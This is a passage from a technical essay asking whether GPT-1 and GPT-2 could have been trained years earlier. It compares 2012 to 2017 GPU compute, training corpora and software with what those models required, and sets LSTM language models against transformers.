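| GNMT, one research model, 2016 | 96 K80s | 1.62 | 4 days |
| Xception (image recognition), 2016 | 60 K80s | 5.0 | 6 days |

Some research teams had far more computing power by the end of 2016 than any well-known result had typically used in 2012. In 2012 most well-known results came from one to eight GPUs, and training GPT-1 on AlexNet's two GPUs would have taken until 2015. By the end of 2015 the speech-recognition team at the Chinese company Baidu was using enough GPUs to train GPT-1 in a month, and a year later Google's translation group could have done it in less than a week.

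From 2015, several laboratories could have trained GPT-1 on hardware they were already using. Before that, training it would have taken more GPUs than was usual for one model.

### Training GPT-1 on AlexNet's card

The GTX 580, the consumer gaming card used to train AlexNet, is a good test of how early there was enough computing power. Epoch AI lists its peak speed as 1.58 teraflop/s, its memory as 3 gigabytes and its price as about $300.

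At 33% utilisation, a GTX 580 delivers about 0.52 teraflop/s. Training GPT-1 took 960 teraflop/s-days, so it would have needed 960 ÷ 0.52, or about 1,840 card-days, which is 64 cards running for 29 days. The cards would have cost about $19,000, not counting the computers to hold them, the network or the electricity.

Memory is a tighter limit than speed. During training, a GPU has to store four numbers for each parameter: its current value, its gradient (which shows how to change it) and Adam's two running averages. At 4 bytes per number, that makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.9 gigabytes for 117 million parameters.

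The remaining 1.1 gigabytes have to hold the activations, the intermediate results used when training works backwards through the network's layers. A rough count from GPT-1's dimensions gives about 0.8 gigabytes for one passage of 512 tokens, including the scores for every possible next token, so only one passage would fit at a time. GPT-1 was trained on batches of 64 passages, so 64 cards could have processed one passage each.

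Adam did not exist in 2012, but a team could have used Adagrad, a method from 2011 that stores one running total per parameter instead of two averages. That would have cut the 1.9 gigabytes to 1.4, though it isn't clear that a transformer would have trained as well with it.

### The large training runs of 2012 and 2013

Two groups trained much larger networks than GPT-1 in these years. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) described DistBelief, Google's software for training one network on many ordinary computers. DistBelief used conventional processors instead of GPUs, partly because, according to the paper, GPUs typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory and gained little speed on models that did not fit. The largest network had 1.7 billion parameters and sorted images into 21,000 categories.

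DistBelief divided the work in two ways. In model parallelism, each machine holds one part of the network, and the machines exchange intermediate results for every batch. In data parallelism, several complete copies of the network learn from different examples and share their parameter updates through a central store.

The speedup from model parallelism depended on the network. The 1.7-billion-parameter image network ran 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one. Each of its units took input from only a small patch of the image, so the machines had little data to exchange. A speech network with 42 million parameters, in which every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, ran only 2.2 times faster on eight machines, and adding more machines slowed it down. A transformer's layers are densely connected like those of the speech network, so the image network is a poor guide to how large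 a transformer DistBelief could have trained.

Data parallelism was more promising. Dean and colleagues ran up to 200 copies of the speech network at once and reached the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the time a single GPU took. Training succeeded even though the copies did not wait for one another and so often worked from slightly outdated parameters.

A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), most of them at Stanford, did something similar with a much smaller cluster. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing) describes how they connected 16 servers with four GTX 680 cards each, 64 in all. They trained an image network with 11.2 billion parameters in about three days. It had 6.5 times as many parameters as the largest DistBelief network and used 2% as many machines.

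As with DistBelief, this run was further from a modern language model than its parameter count suggests. The network was locally connected, so it used each parameter on only a small part of an image, and it was trained on about two passes through 10 million images. A well-optimised program got about 1 teraflop/s out of each card, so 64 cards could do at most about 0.2 petaflop/s-days of computation in three days, a fifth of what was used to train GPT-1.

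At that speed, the same cluster could have trained GPT-1 in 15 days, or in a month at half the speed. The example of 64 GTX 580s is plausible because a group that included university researchers ran 64 comparable cards together in 2013.

That group had trouble finding a good use for its cluster. After training, Coates and colleagues looked for units in the network that had learned to respond to faces, bodies or cats without being told what these were. The best face unit in the 11-billion-parameter network was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% in a network of 1.8 billion parameters. For cats, the figures were 69.4% and 73.0%. The group wrote that it had not yet found a combination of algorithm and architecture that made the larger network much better. This supports the view that progress was limited by ideas, at least in 2013, since these researchers had enough compute for GPT-1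 and were looking for a method that would benefit from it.

### Could 64 cards have worked together?

All of these estimates use peak speeds, but 64 cards with a combined peak of 100 teraflop/s would run far below that if they spent most of their time waiting. Slow code on each card or slow connections between cards could have caused this.

Researchers had solved much of the problem of slow code by 2013. The first program that Coates and colleagues wrote for their main calculation ran at 0.3 teraflop/s on cards capable of more than 1 teraflop/s. They then reorganised the network's work into a series of dense matrix multiplications, for which fast code already existed. An overclocked GTX 580 did such multiplications at 1.22 teraflop/s, and even the slowest of their own main training operations ran at 0.80 teraflop/s. The GPT-1 calculation assumes only 0.52 teraflop/s. A transformer would not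 have needed the reorganising, because it already consists mostly of dense matrix multiplications.

The connections between machines are the more serious objection. With one passage per card, each of the 64 GTX 580s would need about 0.7 seconds to process its share of a batch. The cards would then have to combine their gradients before starting the next batch, and GPT-1's gradients come to 0.47 gigabytes. Coates and colleagues calculated that ordinary Ethernet takes at least 8 seconds to move 1 gigabyte between machines, so moving the gradients would take at least 3.7 seconds. The cards would be idle most of the time, and a month of training would take about six months.

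For this reason the Stanford cluster used InfiniBand, a faster type of network from supercomputing, with a maximum speed of 56 gigabits per second. At that speed, it moves 0.47 gigabytes in about 0.07 seconds. Each server would also have to add up the gradients of its own four cards first and later receive the totals, but the delay would still be well below the 0.7 seconds of computing. InfiniBand was for sale in 2012, but few deep-learning groups had it or the experience to program it.

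Coates and colleagues also found that small networks gained little from being spread over many GPUs. The smallest network they tested had 185 million parameters, more than GPT-1. But they split each network into pieces, one per GPU. They did not give each GPU a complete copy because of the Ethernet delay and because the whole network would then have to fit in one card's memory, which they said could hold about 250 million parameters. GPT-1 is small enough to fit, and InfiniBand removes most of the delay.

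In 2014, Sutskever and colleagues' translation model processed 1,700 words per second on one GPU and 6,300 on eight, so using eight GPUs made it only 3.7 times as fast. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014) describes the same arrangement with a deeper network, which processed 5,400 words per second and took 10 to 14 days to train. Both groups gave each LSTM layer its own GPU and divided the scoring of possible words among other GPUs, so some GPUs had to wait for the rest.

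Training GPT-1 on 64 GTX 580s would have taken about three and a half months at the 9% utilisation that the word counts imply for those LSTMs. That is slow but feasible, and a transformer would probably have achieved higher utilisation.

By 2016, Google was training a translation model across dozens of GPUs. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes training around ten copies of the model, GNMT, at a time, each spread across eight GPUs. The copies shared one set of parameters and updated it without waiting for one another. Reading the sentence in both directions in every encoder layer would have limited each copy to two GPUs working in parallel, so GNMT did this only in the bottom layer, a compromise that a transformer would not have needed.

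The evidence suggests that by about 2013, a group with InfiniBand, 64 gaming cards and engineers able to write their own GPU code had enough computing power to train GPT-1. By 2015 or 2016, one or two good machines were enough. Epoch AI's simulator gives a much more generous answer, but Epoch AI designed it for ideal conditions and had to guess some of the GTX 580's properties, including its network delays. Coates and colleagues' measurements on real cards are better evidence.

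### The runs before the final one

The 0.96 petaflop/s-days cover only GPT-1's final training run. OpenAI notes that its efficiency figures likewise leave out the computing used to develop a model. A team in 2013 without the finished design would have needed trial runs, and each full-sized one would have occupied 64 cards for weeks. Smaller trials would have helped, but their results may not hold at full size.

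By the end of the period, Google was using very large amounts of computing power for this kind of search. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues, 2017) used more than 250,000 GPU-hours to compare several hundred versions of a recurrent translation system. That is over 40 times the 5,760 GPU-hours of GPT-1's final run, although the cards were different. The study appeared in March 2017, three months before the transformer, and was meant to find the best settings for the recurrent architecture that the transformer soon replaced.

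### GPT-2 was a much harder target

GPT-2 needed at least ten times as much compute as GPT-1. OpenAI never published how many tokens it trained GPT-2 on, so estimates of the compute range from about 10^21 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that range corresponds to roughly 11 to 28 passes through the 40 gigabytes of training text.

Training GPT-2 in a month at 33% utilisation would take 740 to 1,850 GTX 580s, costing about $220,000 to $560,000. The model would also not fit on one card. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needs 24 gigabytes before counting activations, which is the entire memory of eight cards. Each copy of the network would have to be split across several cards, which would exchange intermediate results throughout every training step and gradients at the end.

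By 2016, Google had enough total compute even for GPT-2. One of its experiments in neural architecture search, in which a program designs and tests networks automatically, ran on 800 K40 GPUs for 28 days and used 22 to 31 petaflop/s-days, by OpenAI's estimate. Training GPT-2 took about 12 to 29. But the 800 GPUs trained 12,800 small, separate networks. The GNMT ensemble, which used about as much compute as the lower estimate for GPT-2, also consisted of several separate models. To train GPT-2, hundreds of GPUs would have had to work on the same network for weeks. According to OpenAI's survey, large results between 2014 and 2016 usually used 10 to 100 GPUs, with diminishing returns from adding more.

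## Were the text and the software available?

Besides processors, a laboratory needed text to train on and software to do the training. GPT-1 needed little text. It was trained with 100 passes over about 5 gigabytes of books, which would have filled half a percent of an ordinary 1-terabyte hard disk in 2012. Researchers had been building language models from far larger collections since at least 2007, but they mostly stored the text in forms that would have been of little use for training a transformer.

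### The large collections

Most language models before 2013 were n-gram models, where an n-gram is a run of n words. A 5-gram model predicts the next word from the previous four, using counts of how often each run of five words occurs in the training text. Most runs are rare, so the models improve with huge amounts of text. Brants, Popat and colleagues trained n-gram models at Google on up to 2 trillion tokens (*Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, 2007), at least 1,600 times as much text as the books GPT-1 was trained on.

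Google released n-gram counts from a trillion tokens of text in 2006, but outsiders could not get the text itself. A GPT-style model can't learn from the counts because they contain no passage longer than five words.

Outside Google, the largest source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014), in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, processed its crawls from 2012 and 2013 on what they call a small cluster. They separated the text by language, which took less than a week, and then deleted duplicate lines, which removed about 80% of the English. Much of the deleted text came from page templates, and a model trained on the raw text would have spent much of its training learning to predict it. The line "Add to" occurred 1.4 billion times, and "Unblock User" 700 million times.

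One small university group had 975 billion English tokens, about three times as many as OpenAI later used to train GPT-3. The quantity of text was therefore no obstacle by 2013.

| Collection | Public by | Size | Long continuous passages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's n-gram training text | Never released | Up to 2 trillion tokens | Only inside Google |
| One Billion Word Benchmark, a test for language models | December 2013 | 0.83 billion words | No |
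| English Common Crawl text from Buck and colleagues | 2014 | 975 billion tokens | Only in the original crawl |
| BooksCorpus, used for GPT-1 | 2015 | 0.98 billion words | Yes |
| WebText, used for GPT-2 | Never released | 40 gigabytes, or roughly 8 to 10 billion tokens | Yes |

### Shuffled sentences

In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) built a free dataset on which anyone could compare language models. They took English news text from a translation workshop and removed duplicate sentences, which cut it from 2.9 billion words to 0.83 billion. The text was already shuffled when they got it, and they put the remaining sentences in random order again. They warned that the benchmark was therefore no use for testing models that draw on earlier sentences.

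Shuffling sentences does almost no harm to a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the previous four, but it removes much of the benefit of a transformer's longer context. GPT-1 had a context of 512 tokens, and a sentence in a news story has perhaps 25 words. In shuffled text, everything before the current sentence is unrelated to it. Suppose a paragraph begins "Anna said she would resign" and the next sentence starts with "Her". In the original order, a model can learn that "Her" refers to Anna and that the sentence is probably about a job. After shuffling, the previous sentence might be about football.

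GPT-2's results show how much this can matter. Radford and colleagues tested the model on eight language-modelling datasets without further training, and it beat the best published result on seven. One of these, LAMBADA, tests the ability to predict the last word of a passage, for which a person needs at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 lowered the perplexity on it from 99.8 to 8.6. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where GPT-2's perplexity was 42.2 and the best earlier model's was 21.8.

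Shuffling only partly explains that bad score. The rival model had trained on the benchmark's own news text and GPT-2 had not, which matters more on a large dataset than on a small one. The rival, Transformer-XL (2019), was also a transformer, so the architecture can do well on single sentences. Shuffling hides only the part of a transformer's advantage that comes from long context, but someone who tested one on the obvious public benchmark in 2014 would have missed that part entirely.

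In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) still described the benchmark as a common way to measure language models, but objected that its news from 2011 was going out of date. A large public benchmark made of whole articles appeared only in 2016, with WikiText-103, which contains about 100 million words from Wikipedia.

Buck and colleagues' Common Crawl text had a similar fault. To find duplicates without holding every line in memory, they sorted lines into files by a hash, a number computed from the line's contents, so that identical lines went into the same file. The English text on their download page, *Data Release*, is in this form, so neighbouring lines of a web page are usually in different files. They also split the text into sentences, after which the average line had about 16 tokens, so a 512-token passage from one of these files would contain about 30 unrelated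 lines.

None of this was a real barrier, because Common Crawl kept its pages whole. A team that wanted continuous text could have removed duplicates from the original pages without breaking them up. People didn't do this because they didn't need continuous text for the language models they were building.

### Could someone have collected the same books in 2012?

Zhu, Kiros and colleagues (2015) built BooksCorpus for *Aligning Books and Movies*, which matched scenes in films to passages in the novels behind them. To compare sentences, they trained a recurrent network to turn a sentence into a vector and then reconstruct the sentences before and after it. This required continuous text, so they downloaded 11,038 free books, choosing those with more than 20,000 words. OpenAI later used BooksCorpus as the language-modelling text for GPT-1.

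The collection was not assembled very carefully. Bandy and Vincent obtained the original files and reported in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) that they contained only 7,185 different books. The rest were copies, mostly because the same book appeared under several genres, and six books appeared five times each. Another 98 files were empty. More than a quarter of the collection was romance.

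OpenAI's figure of about 5 gigabytes fits the full 985 million words at roughly five characters per word, which suggests that the duplicate novels were still in the data when OpenAI trained GPT-1. If so, GPT-1 went through some novels 500 times. It still worked, so a team in 2012 would not have needed especially clean data.

The 7,185 different books in BooksCorpus came from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own e-books. Smashwords (2012) counted 6,000 books in its catalogue at the end of 2009, 92,500 at the end of 2011 and 190,500 at the end of 2012, and Publishers Weekly gives 336,400 for 2014. BooksCorpus contains about 2.1% of the 2014 catalogue. If the same share of books had been free and long enough in earlier years, the same search would have found about 4,100 at the end of 2012 and about 2,000 at the end of 2011.

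The exact collection was not available in 2012, but more than half as much text of the same kind was. A team could have made up the difference with Wikipedia or Project Gutenberg, which already had tens of thousands of out-of-copyright books online. The added text would have been older or drier in style, and the model might have done a little worse on tests about everyday events, such as choosing the ending of a short story. This probably would not have delayed anyone by more than a few weeks.

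A cautious company might have worried about copyright. Bandy and Vincent found hundreds of requests in the BookCorpus files that readers buy the book if they had not already, and other notices that prohibited redistribution. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless offered the collection for download from their website for some time.

### GPT-2's text was harder to get early

GPT-2 needed about eight times as much text as GPT-1, and free novels could not have supplied that much. Even in 2021, the free books publicly listed on Smashwords held 1.77 billion words, or perhaps 9 gigabytes, by Bandy and Vincent's count.

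Radford and colleagues at OpenAI first looked at Common Crawl but found many pages of poor quality, as had an earlier group that described much of the content as "mostly unintelligible". The OpenAI researchers instead used votes on Reddit, a discussion site where people share links, as a filter. They collected every outbound link posted up to December 2017 that had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for how much other users liked a post. That gave 45 million links. They then extracted the text, removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages, and did some further cleaning, which left about 8 million documents.

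Radford and colleagues give no breakdown by year, so the size of a Reddit collection in 2012 or 2014 is guesswork. Two assumed growth rates give a rough idea:

| If the collection had grown by | End of 2012 | End of 2014 | End of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 5 GB | 12 GB | 40 GB |
| 100% a year | 1 GB | 5 GB | 40 GB |

These figures are probably somewhat low, because many pages linked in 2010 had disappeared before OpenAI collected its data, and a scrape in 2012 would have caught more of them. Even so, by about 2014 Reddit would have provided enough text for GPT-1 but far too little for GPT-2. Lowering the threshold from 3 karma would have added more pages but lowered their average quality, and a scrape in 2012 could still have used only the votes cast by then.

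The alternative was to filter Common Crawl automatically. Robert Moore and William Lewis had published a suitable method in 2010. It scores each piece of text with two small language models, one trained on the kind of text you want and one on general text, and keeps the pieces that the first model predicts well relative to the second. With 975 billion tokens to choose from, a team could have thrown away 99% and still had as much text as WebText.

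It is less certain that the result would have been as good, since the quality of training text has turned out, since 2019, to matter a great deal. Buck and colleagues' tests of the text available at the time gave mixed results. They compared 5-gram models trained on Common Crawl with models trained on smaller, cleaner sources, such as news and parliamentary debates, and tested both on recent news articles. In English, Common Crawl did much better, with a perplexity of 58.6 against 93.8 for all the clean sources combined. In French, where they had only 49 billion tokens from the web, the clean sources did better, with 62.0 against 65.8. The larger amount of web text therefore made up for its lower quality in English but not in French, though a 5-gram model is a poor guide to what a transformer would have learned from either kind of text.

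Text would have been a much more serious problem in 2005, the year of dynomight's supercomputer example. A reader of dynomight's essay doubted that anyone could then have found 40 gigabytes of text, the amount used to train GPT-2, and was probably right about most people. Reddit was new, and Smashwords and Common Crawl did not exist. But a search-engine company such as Google could have done it, since it already had copies of much of the web.

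### Writing the program

Training needs a gradient for every parameter. Deriving the gradients by hand for a deep network is slow, and mistakes are hard to spot because a network with a wrong gradient often still learns, but poorly. Automatic differentiation removes most of this work. The programmer writes the calculation that turns tokens into predictions, and the software computes the gradients.

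| Software | Released | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA and cuBLAS (Nvidia) | 2007 | General programming of GPUs, with fast matrix multiplication |
| Theano (University of Montreal) | Described in 2010 | Automatic differentiation and generated GPU code |
| Torch7 | 2011 | Ready-made layers, each with its gradient code |
| cuDNN (Nvidia) | September 2014 | Tuned GPU routines, at first mainly for image networks |
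| TensorFlow (Google) | November 2015 | Automatic differentiation, with training across machines from 2016 |

A team could have written a transformer in Theano in 2012. Besides looking up token vectors, a transformer only needs matrix multiplications, softmaxes, additions and simple functions of single numbers, and Theano had all of these. Bahdanau and colleagues used Theano for the first attention system. cuDNN would not have made much difference, because its early versions mostly sped up convolutions, which a transformer does not use.

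Some of the best groups didn't use such libraries. Sutskever and colleagues wrote their 2014 translation system in C++. Chelba and colleagues trained their recurrent language models on a single machine without GPUs. They made training 20 to 50 times faster with their own techniques, such as spreading the work over all the processor's threads and cutting the number of output parameters by 90%, but their largest model still took ten days to train. It had 20 billion parameters, and they believed it was the largest recurrent language model anyone had reported. Nearly all of those parameters must have been in an n-gram component that ran alongside the network, since the total was the same whether the network had 256 units or 1,024.

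Using many GPUs was harder, because Theano in 2012 could run a model on only one. A team with 64 cards would have had to write its own code to combine their gradients and keep all 64 copies of the model identical. It would also have had to save the model regularly, so that it would not lose weeks of work when a card broke. Supercomputer programmers already had a standard tool for passing data between processors, called MPI, and Coates and colleagues used it for their cluster in 2013. By 2016, Nvidia's NCCL library could combine the gradients within one machine with a single command.

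One or two good engineers could probably have written all this in a few months, so the missing software would not have prevented anyone from training a finished design. It would have hindered the search for that design more, because each variant to be tested meant more code to write and debug. Even with TensorFlow, the transformer's inventors replaced their first codebase during the project. They credit the new one, tensor2tensor, with "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research".

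## Could LSTM language models have done the job instead?

By about 2015, a well-equipped laboratory had the processors, text and software to train GPT-1. Recurrent networks were already used for language modelling, and several groups built large ones between 2011 and 2017. Google trained one with about 90% of GPT-1's compute more than two years before GPT-1 appeared. If such networks could have done the same job, GPT-style pre-training could have begun without the transformer.

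### The character models of 2011 and 2013

In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2011), Sutskever, Martens and Hinton trained a network with 4.9 million parameters to predict text one character at a time. Training on each 100-megabyte collection of text took about five days on eight GPUs. The network used a recurrent design other than the LSTM, in which each incoming character determines how the memory changes. Its output was mostly grammatical, contained few non-words and usually had matching brackets, but made little sense. Given the opening "The meaning of life is", it continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction".

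Sutskever and colleagues wrote that with millions of units and billions of connections, "brute force alone" might be enough to reach "an even higher standard of performance", though this would take considerably more computing power. That was a more modest claim than a forecast of GPT, although Sutskever later co-wrote the GPT-1 paper. Their results suggested that the network's size was the limit, since about ten times as much Wikipedia text improved the same network only from 1.60 to 1.55 bits per character (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better).

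In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), Graves trained a true LSTM with seven layers and 21.3 million parameters on 96 million bytes of Wikipedia. The model produced headings, lists and article text in roughly the right order, but the text made sense only for a phrase at a time. The last complete article in the training data was about intercontinental ballistic missiles, and missiles appeared throughout the sample.

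Graves thought a larger network or more data might help, but it seemed to him "futile to expect meaningful language" from a machine with no experience of the world. He had little evidence about what scale could do. Training on four passes through his data took about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly 1/1,700 of the compute used to train GPT-1.

### Pre-training an LSTM in 2015

*Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (Dai and Le, 2015) introduced the pre-trained LSTM classifier that OpenAI later named as a forerunner of GPT-1. They tried pre-training the LSTM to predict the next word, as GPT-1 does, and separately as an autoencoder, which reads a whole document into its memory and then reproduces it.

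| Pre-training | Errors on IMDB film reviews | Errors on newsgroup emails | Errors on Rotten Tomatoes sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 18.0% | 20.3% |
| Next word | 7.6% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Autoencoder | 7.2% | 15.6% | 20.3% |

Both methods helped a great deal on long documents and made training more stable. Without pre-training, the LSTM for film reviews broke down when Dai and Le gave it more units or trained it over longer stretches of text.

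The differences between the two methods are small, and the paper is inconsistent about one of them, since its text gives 9.0% rather than 7.6% for next-word prediction on IMDB. Dai and Le still favoured the autoencoder, suggesting that next-word prediction trains the memory to hold only what helps with the next few words. They pre-trained the autoencoder on an extra 7.9 million Amazon film reviews, and its error on Rotten Tomatoes fell to 16.7%. They report no such test for next-word prediction. That test would have been the closest thing to GPT-1 in 2015.

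A year later, *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) applied next-word pre-training to translation. It initialized the encoder and decoder with the weights of two language models, one trained on source-language text and the other on target-language text.

### Google's billion-word LSTM

Until 2016, recurrent networks usually did worse than n-gram models on large collections of text unless researchers combined the two. That year, *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues) reported a recurrent network that lowered the best single-model perplexity on the One Billion Word Benchmark from 51.3 to 30.0. Training took three weeks on 32 K40 GPUs.

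The LSTMs that Jozefowicz and colleagues trained improved steadily with size. Perplexity was 54.1 with 2.4 million parameters in the recurrent layer, 48.2 with 4.7 million and 43.7 with 9.4 million, so each doubling cut it by about 10%. Their largest network, with 151 million, reached 30.6, a cut of about 8.5% for each of four more doublings. The gains had not levelled off, but they stopped there because nothing larger would fit in a GPU's memory.

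The training run was very similar to GPT-1's. By the figures in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), the 151-million-parameter LSTM went through 829 million words about 100 times. GPT-1 also went through its training text, the 985-million-word BooksCorpus, 100 times. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per word gives 6 × 151 million × 82.9 billion, or 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP, for the LSTM, compared with 8.3 × 10^19 for GPT-1. An estimate based on the measured speed of the GPUs is nearly the same.

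In early 2016 Google used almost exactly as much compute as GPT-1 to train an LSTM language model, but it trained the model on shuffled sentences, so training taught it little about longer passages. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) shows how little memory the shuffled-sentence benchmark required. An LSTM limited to the previous 12 words reached a perplexity of 49, against 48 for one that read the whole sentence so far.

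Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google judged their model by its perplexity and did not fine-tune it for other tasks. In February 2018, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington introduced ELMo, a similar LSTM language model trained on the same benchmark. They fed its internal vectors into other systems and improved the best results on six language tasks. The Google model would probably have served the same purpose two years earlier.

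### Bigger models and better text in 2017

Shazeer and colleagues found a way around the memory limit. They placed a "mixture of experts" between two LSTM layers. It consists of up to 131,072 small networks and a learned selector that sends each word to four of them. This lets the model have a huge number of parameters without using most of them on any given word. They trained versions on 100 billion words of Google News, using 32 to 128 GPUs.

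The best version had 69 billion parameters and a perplexity of 28.9, compared with 47.0 for an ordinary LSTM that did about the same amount of computation per word. A version with 138 billion parameters did slightly worse. Shazeer and colleagues wrote that their goal was a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion words, so at least one group wanted to build enormous language models before the transformer. But the 69-billion-parameter model was also trained on shuffled sentences, and it used only about 9 million parameters per word.

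OpenAI's LSTM of April 2017 was much closer in approach to GPT-1. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant on 82 million Amazon product reviews, one byte at a time. The model had about 82 million parameters, nearly the same as the 85 million in GPT-1's layers. One pass through the 38 billion bytes took about a month on four GPUs.

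Although the training reviews weren't labelled as favourable or unfavourable, one of the network's 4,096 units tracked sentiment. That unit alone could classify IMDB film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 raised this only to 92.9%. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network mostly generated reviews with the matching sentiment. On single sentences from film reviews, a simple classifier built on the network scored 91.8%, a record at the time. GPT-1 later scored 91.3% on a version of the same test.

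The LSTM did less well on longer documents about other subjects. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew 10,000-fold. It reached 95.2%, while a linear classifier that used only runs of up to five words reached 95.6%. Radford and colleagues gave several possible reasons: the network was trained only on product reviews, the classifier on top was very simple, and working byte by byte seemed to make the network give most weight to the last few sentences of a document. They proposed a better architecture, a larger model and a wider mix of text. Fourteen months later, Radford, Sutskever and two other colleagues published GPT-1, a transformer trained on books.

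| Model | Parameters used per token | Text processed in training | Compute relative to GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graves, 2013 | 21 million | 0.4 billion bytes | 0.06% |
| Jozefowicz and colleagues, 2016 | 151 million | 83 billion words | 90% |
| Shazeer and colleagues, January 2017 | 9 million | 100 billion words | 7% |
| Radford and colleagues, April 2017 | 82 million | 38 billion bytes | 22% |

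The last column applies the 6 × parameters × tokens rule and leaves out the scoring of possible next words.

### GPT-1 with an LSTM inside

The GPT-1 paper tested this directly by replacing the transformer with a single-layer LSTM of 2,048 units and keeping the rest of the method. The average score across the paper's tasks fell from 74.7 to 69.1. The transformer without any pre-training scored 59.9, more than 9 points below the pre-trained LSTM.

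The test may be a little unfair to the LSTM, because a single layer of that width has roughly 25 to 35 million parameters, depending on the size of its word vectors, while the transformer's layers have 85 million. A larger LSTM might have closed some of the gap. On this evidence, an LSTM trained on books in 2015 or 2016 would have been a useful, general-purpose starting point for language tasks, though somewhat worse than GPT-1. It is harder to say whether anyone could have turned it into something like GPT-3.

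### Why an LSTM has to read in order

At each token, an LSTM updates its memory like this:

new memory = f × old memory + i × candidate

The candidate is the new information. The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the candidate to add. Each number in the memory has its own f, i and candidate. The network calculates all three from the current token and its own output for the previous token, so it must process the tokens in order.

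Each of GPT-1's training batches contained 64 passages of 512 tokens, or 32,768 tokens in all. A transformer layer can multiply all 32,768 vectors by its parameters at once. An LSTM layer can only multiply 64 at a time, one from each passage, and must repeat this 512 times. A GPU takes almost as long to multiply 64 vectors as several hundred, so most of its capacity goes unused with the LSTM.

A laboratory can keep its GPUs busier by training on more passages at once. Shazeer and colleagues used batches of about 300,000 words for their ordinary LSTMs and got 1.07 to 1.29 teraflop/s from GPUs with a peak of 4.29, a utilisation of 25% to 30%. That is not far below the 33% that OpenAI assumed for GPT-1, and well above the roughly 9% of the 2014 translation LSTMs. Increasing the batch size eventually stops speeding up learning, but Kaplan and colleagues put the best size for their largest models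 at 1 to 2 million tokens towards the end of training, which is roughly 2,000 passages or more at 512 tokens each. Idle GPUs therefore probably would not have prevented a laboratory from training large LSTMs, though they were a serious problem for small ones.

Reading in order also limits how far back an LSTM learns to remember. Training has to store the results of every step and then work backwards through them, which takes time and computer memory, so researchers limited how far back it went. Jozefowicz and colleagues went back 20 words, Graves 100 bytes and Radford and colleagues 256 bytes. The LSTM's memory still carried over from one stretch to the next, but training could not directly adjust the network to store something that became useful 300 words later.

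The same dependence also limited the use of the mixture of experts. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that the mixture would work even better inside the LSTM's own update, but the experts would then have had to process a passage's tokens one at a time instead of in one batch.

### A memory that never grows

The largest LSTM that Jozefowicz and colleagues trained had two layers, each of which carried 9,216 numbers from one word to the next. The total was 18,432, however long the text.

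Each of GPT-1's 12 layers calculates a key and a value for every token, each made up of 768 numbers. That is also 18,432 numbers (12 × 2 × 768), but GPT-1 has that many for every token. By the end of a 512-token passage, attention can use 9.4 million numbers.

Doubling the number of units in an LSTM's memory requires about four times as many recurrent parameters and four times as much computation, because every number in the memory can influence every other at the next step. Jozefowicz and colleagues reduced both by compressing the 8,192 numbers in each layer to 1,024 before passing them to the next step's gates.

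In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text with the same context length, and compared how well each predicted tokens at different positions in a passage. Near the beginning, the LSTMs did as well as transformers of the same size. But the LSTMs' predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers' predictions kept improving through all 1,024. The transformers' overall advantage therefore came from making better use of long contexts.

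This helps explain why the LSTMs of 2016 and 2017 looked so good, since single sentences are too short for the problem to appear. It also suggests that a scaled-up LSTM would have made a poor GPT-3, whose most striking ability was to pick up a task from examples in the text. Ten or more worked examples can take up hundreds of tokens, and an LSTM of this kind would have made little use of the early ones.

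### How later recurrent networks removed the limits

Researchers have since shown that recurrent networks don't have to work this way. In the October 2024 paper *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, Leo Feng, Frederick Tung, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues simplified the LSTM so that its gates and candidate depend only on the current token, not on the previous output.

Each step then has the form "multiply the memory by a and add b", and the network can calculate a and b for every token in advance. Two such steps in a row make another step of the same form:

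a₂ × (a₁ × memory + b₁) + b₂ = (a₁a₂) × memory + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A processor can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This method, called a parallel scan, gets through 512 tokens in about nine rounds instead of 512 steps in a row. An ordinary LSTM can't use it, because its a and b depend on the memory itself.

Feng and colleagues reported that their simplified networks trained about 175 times as fast on sequences of 512 tokens. The gain would have been far smaller for the LSTMs that Shazeer and colleagues trained, because those already ran at more than a quarter of the GPUs' peak speed. Running the GPUs at full peak speed could have made training at most four times as fast. In a language-modelling test, the simplified networks matched a transformer almost exactly, but they were trained only on the works of Shakespeare, which is far too little text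 to show how the networks behave at scale.

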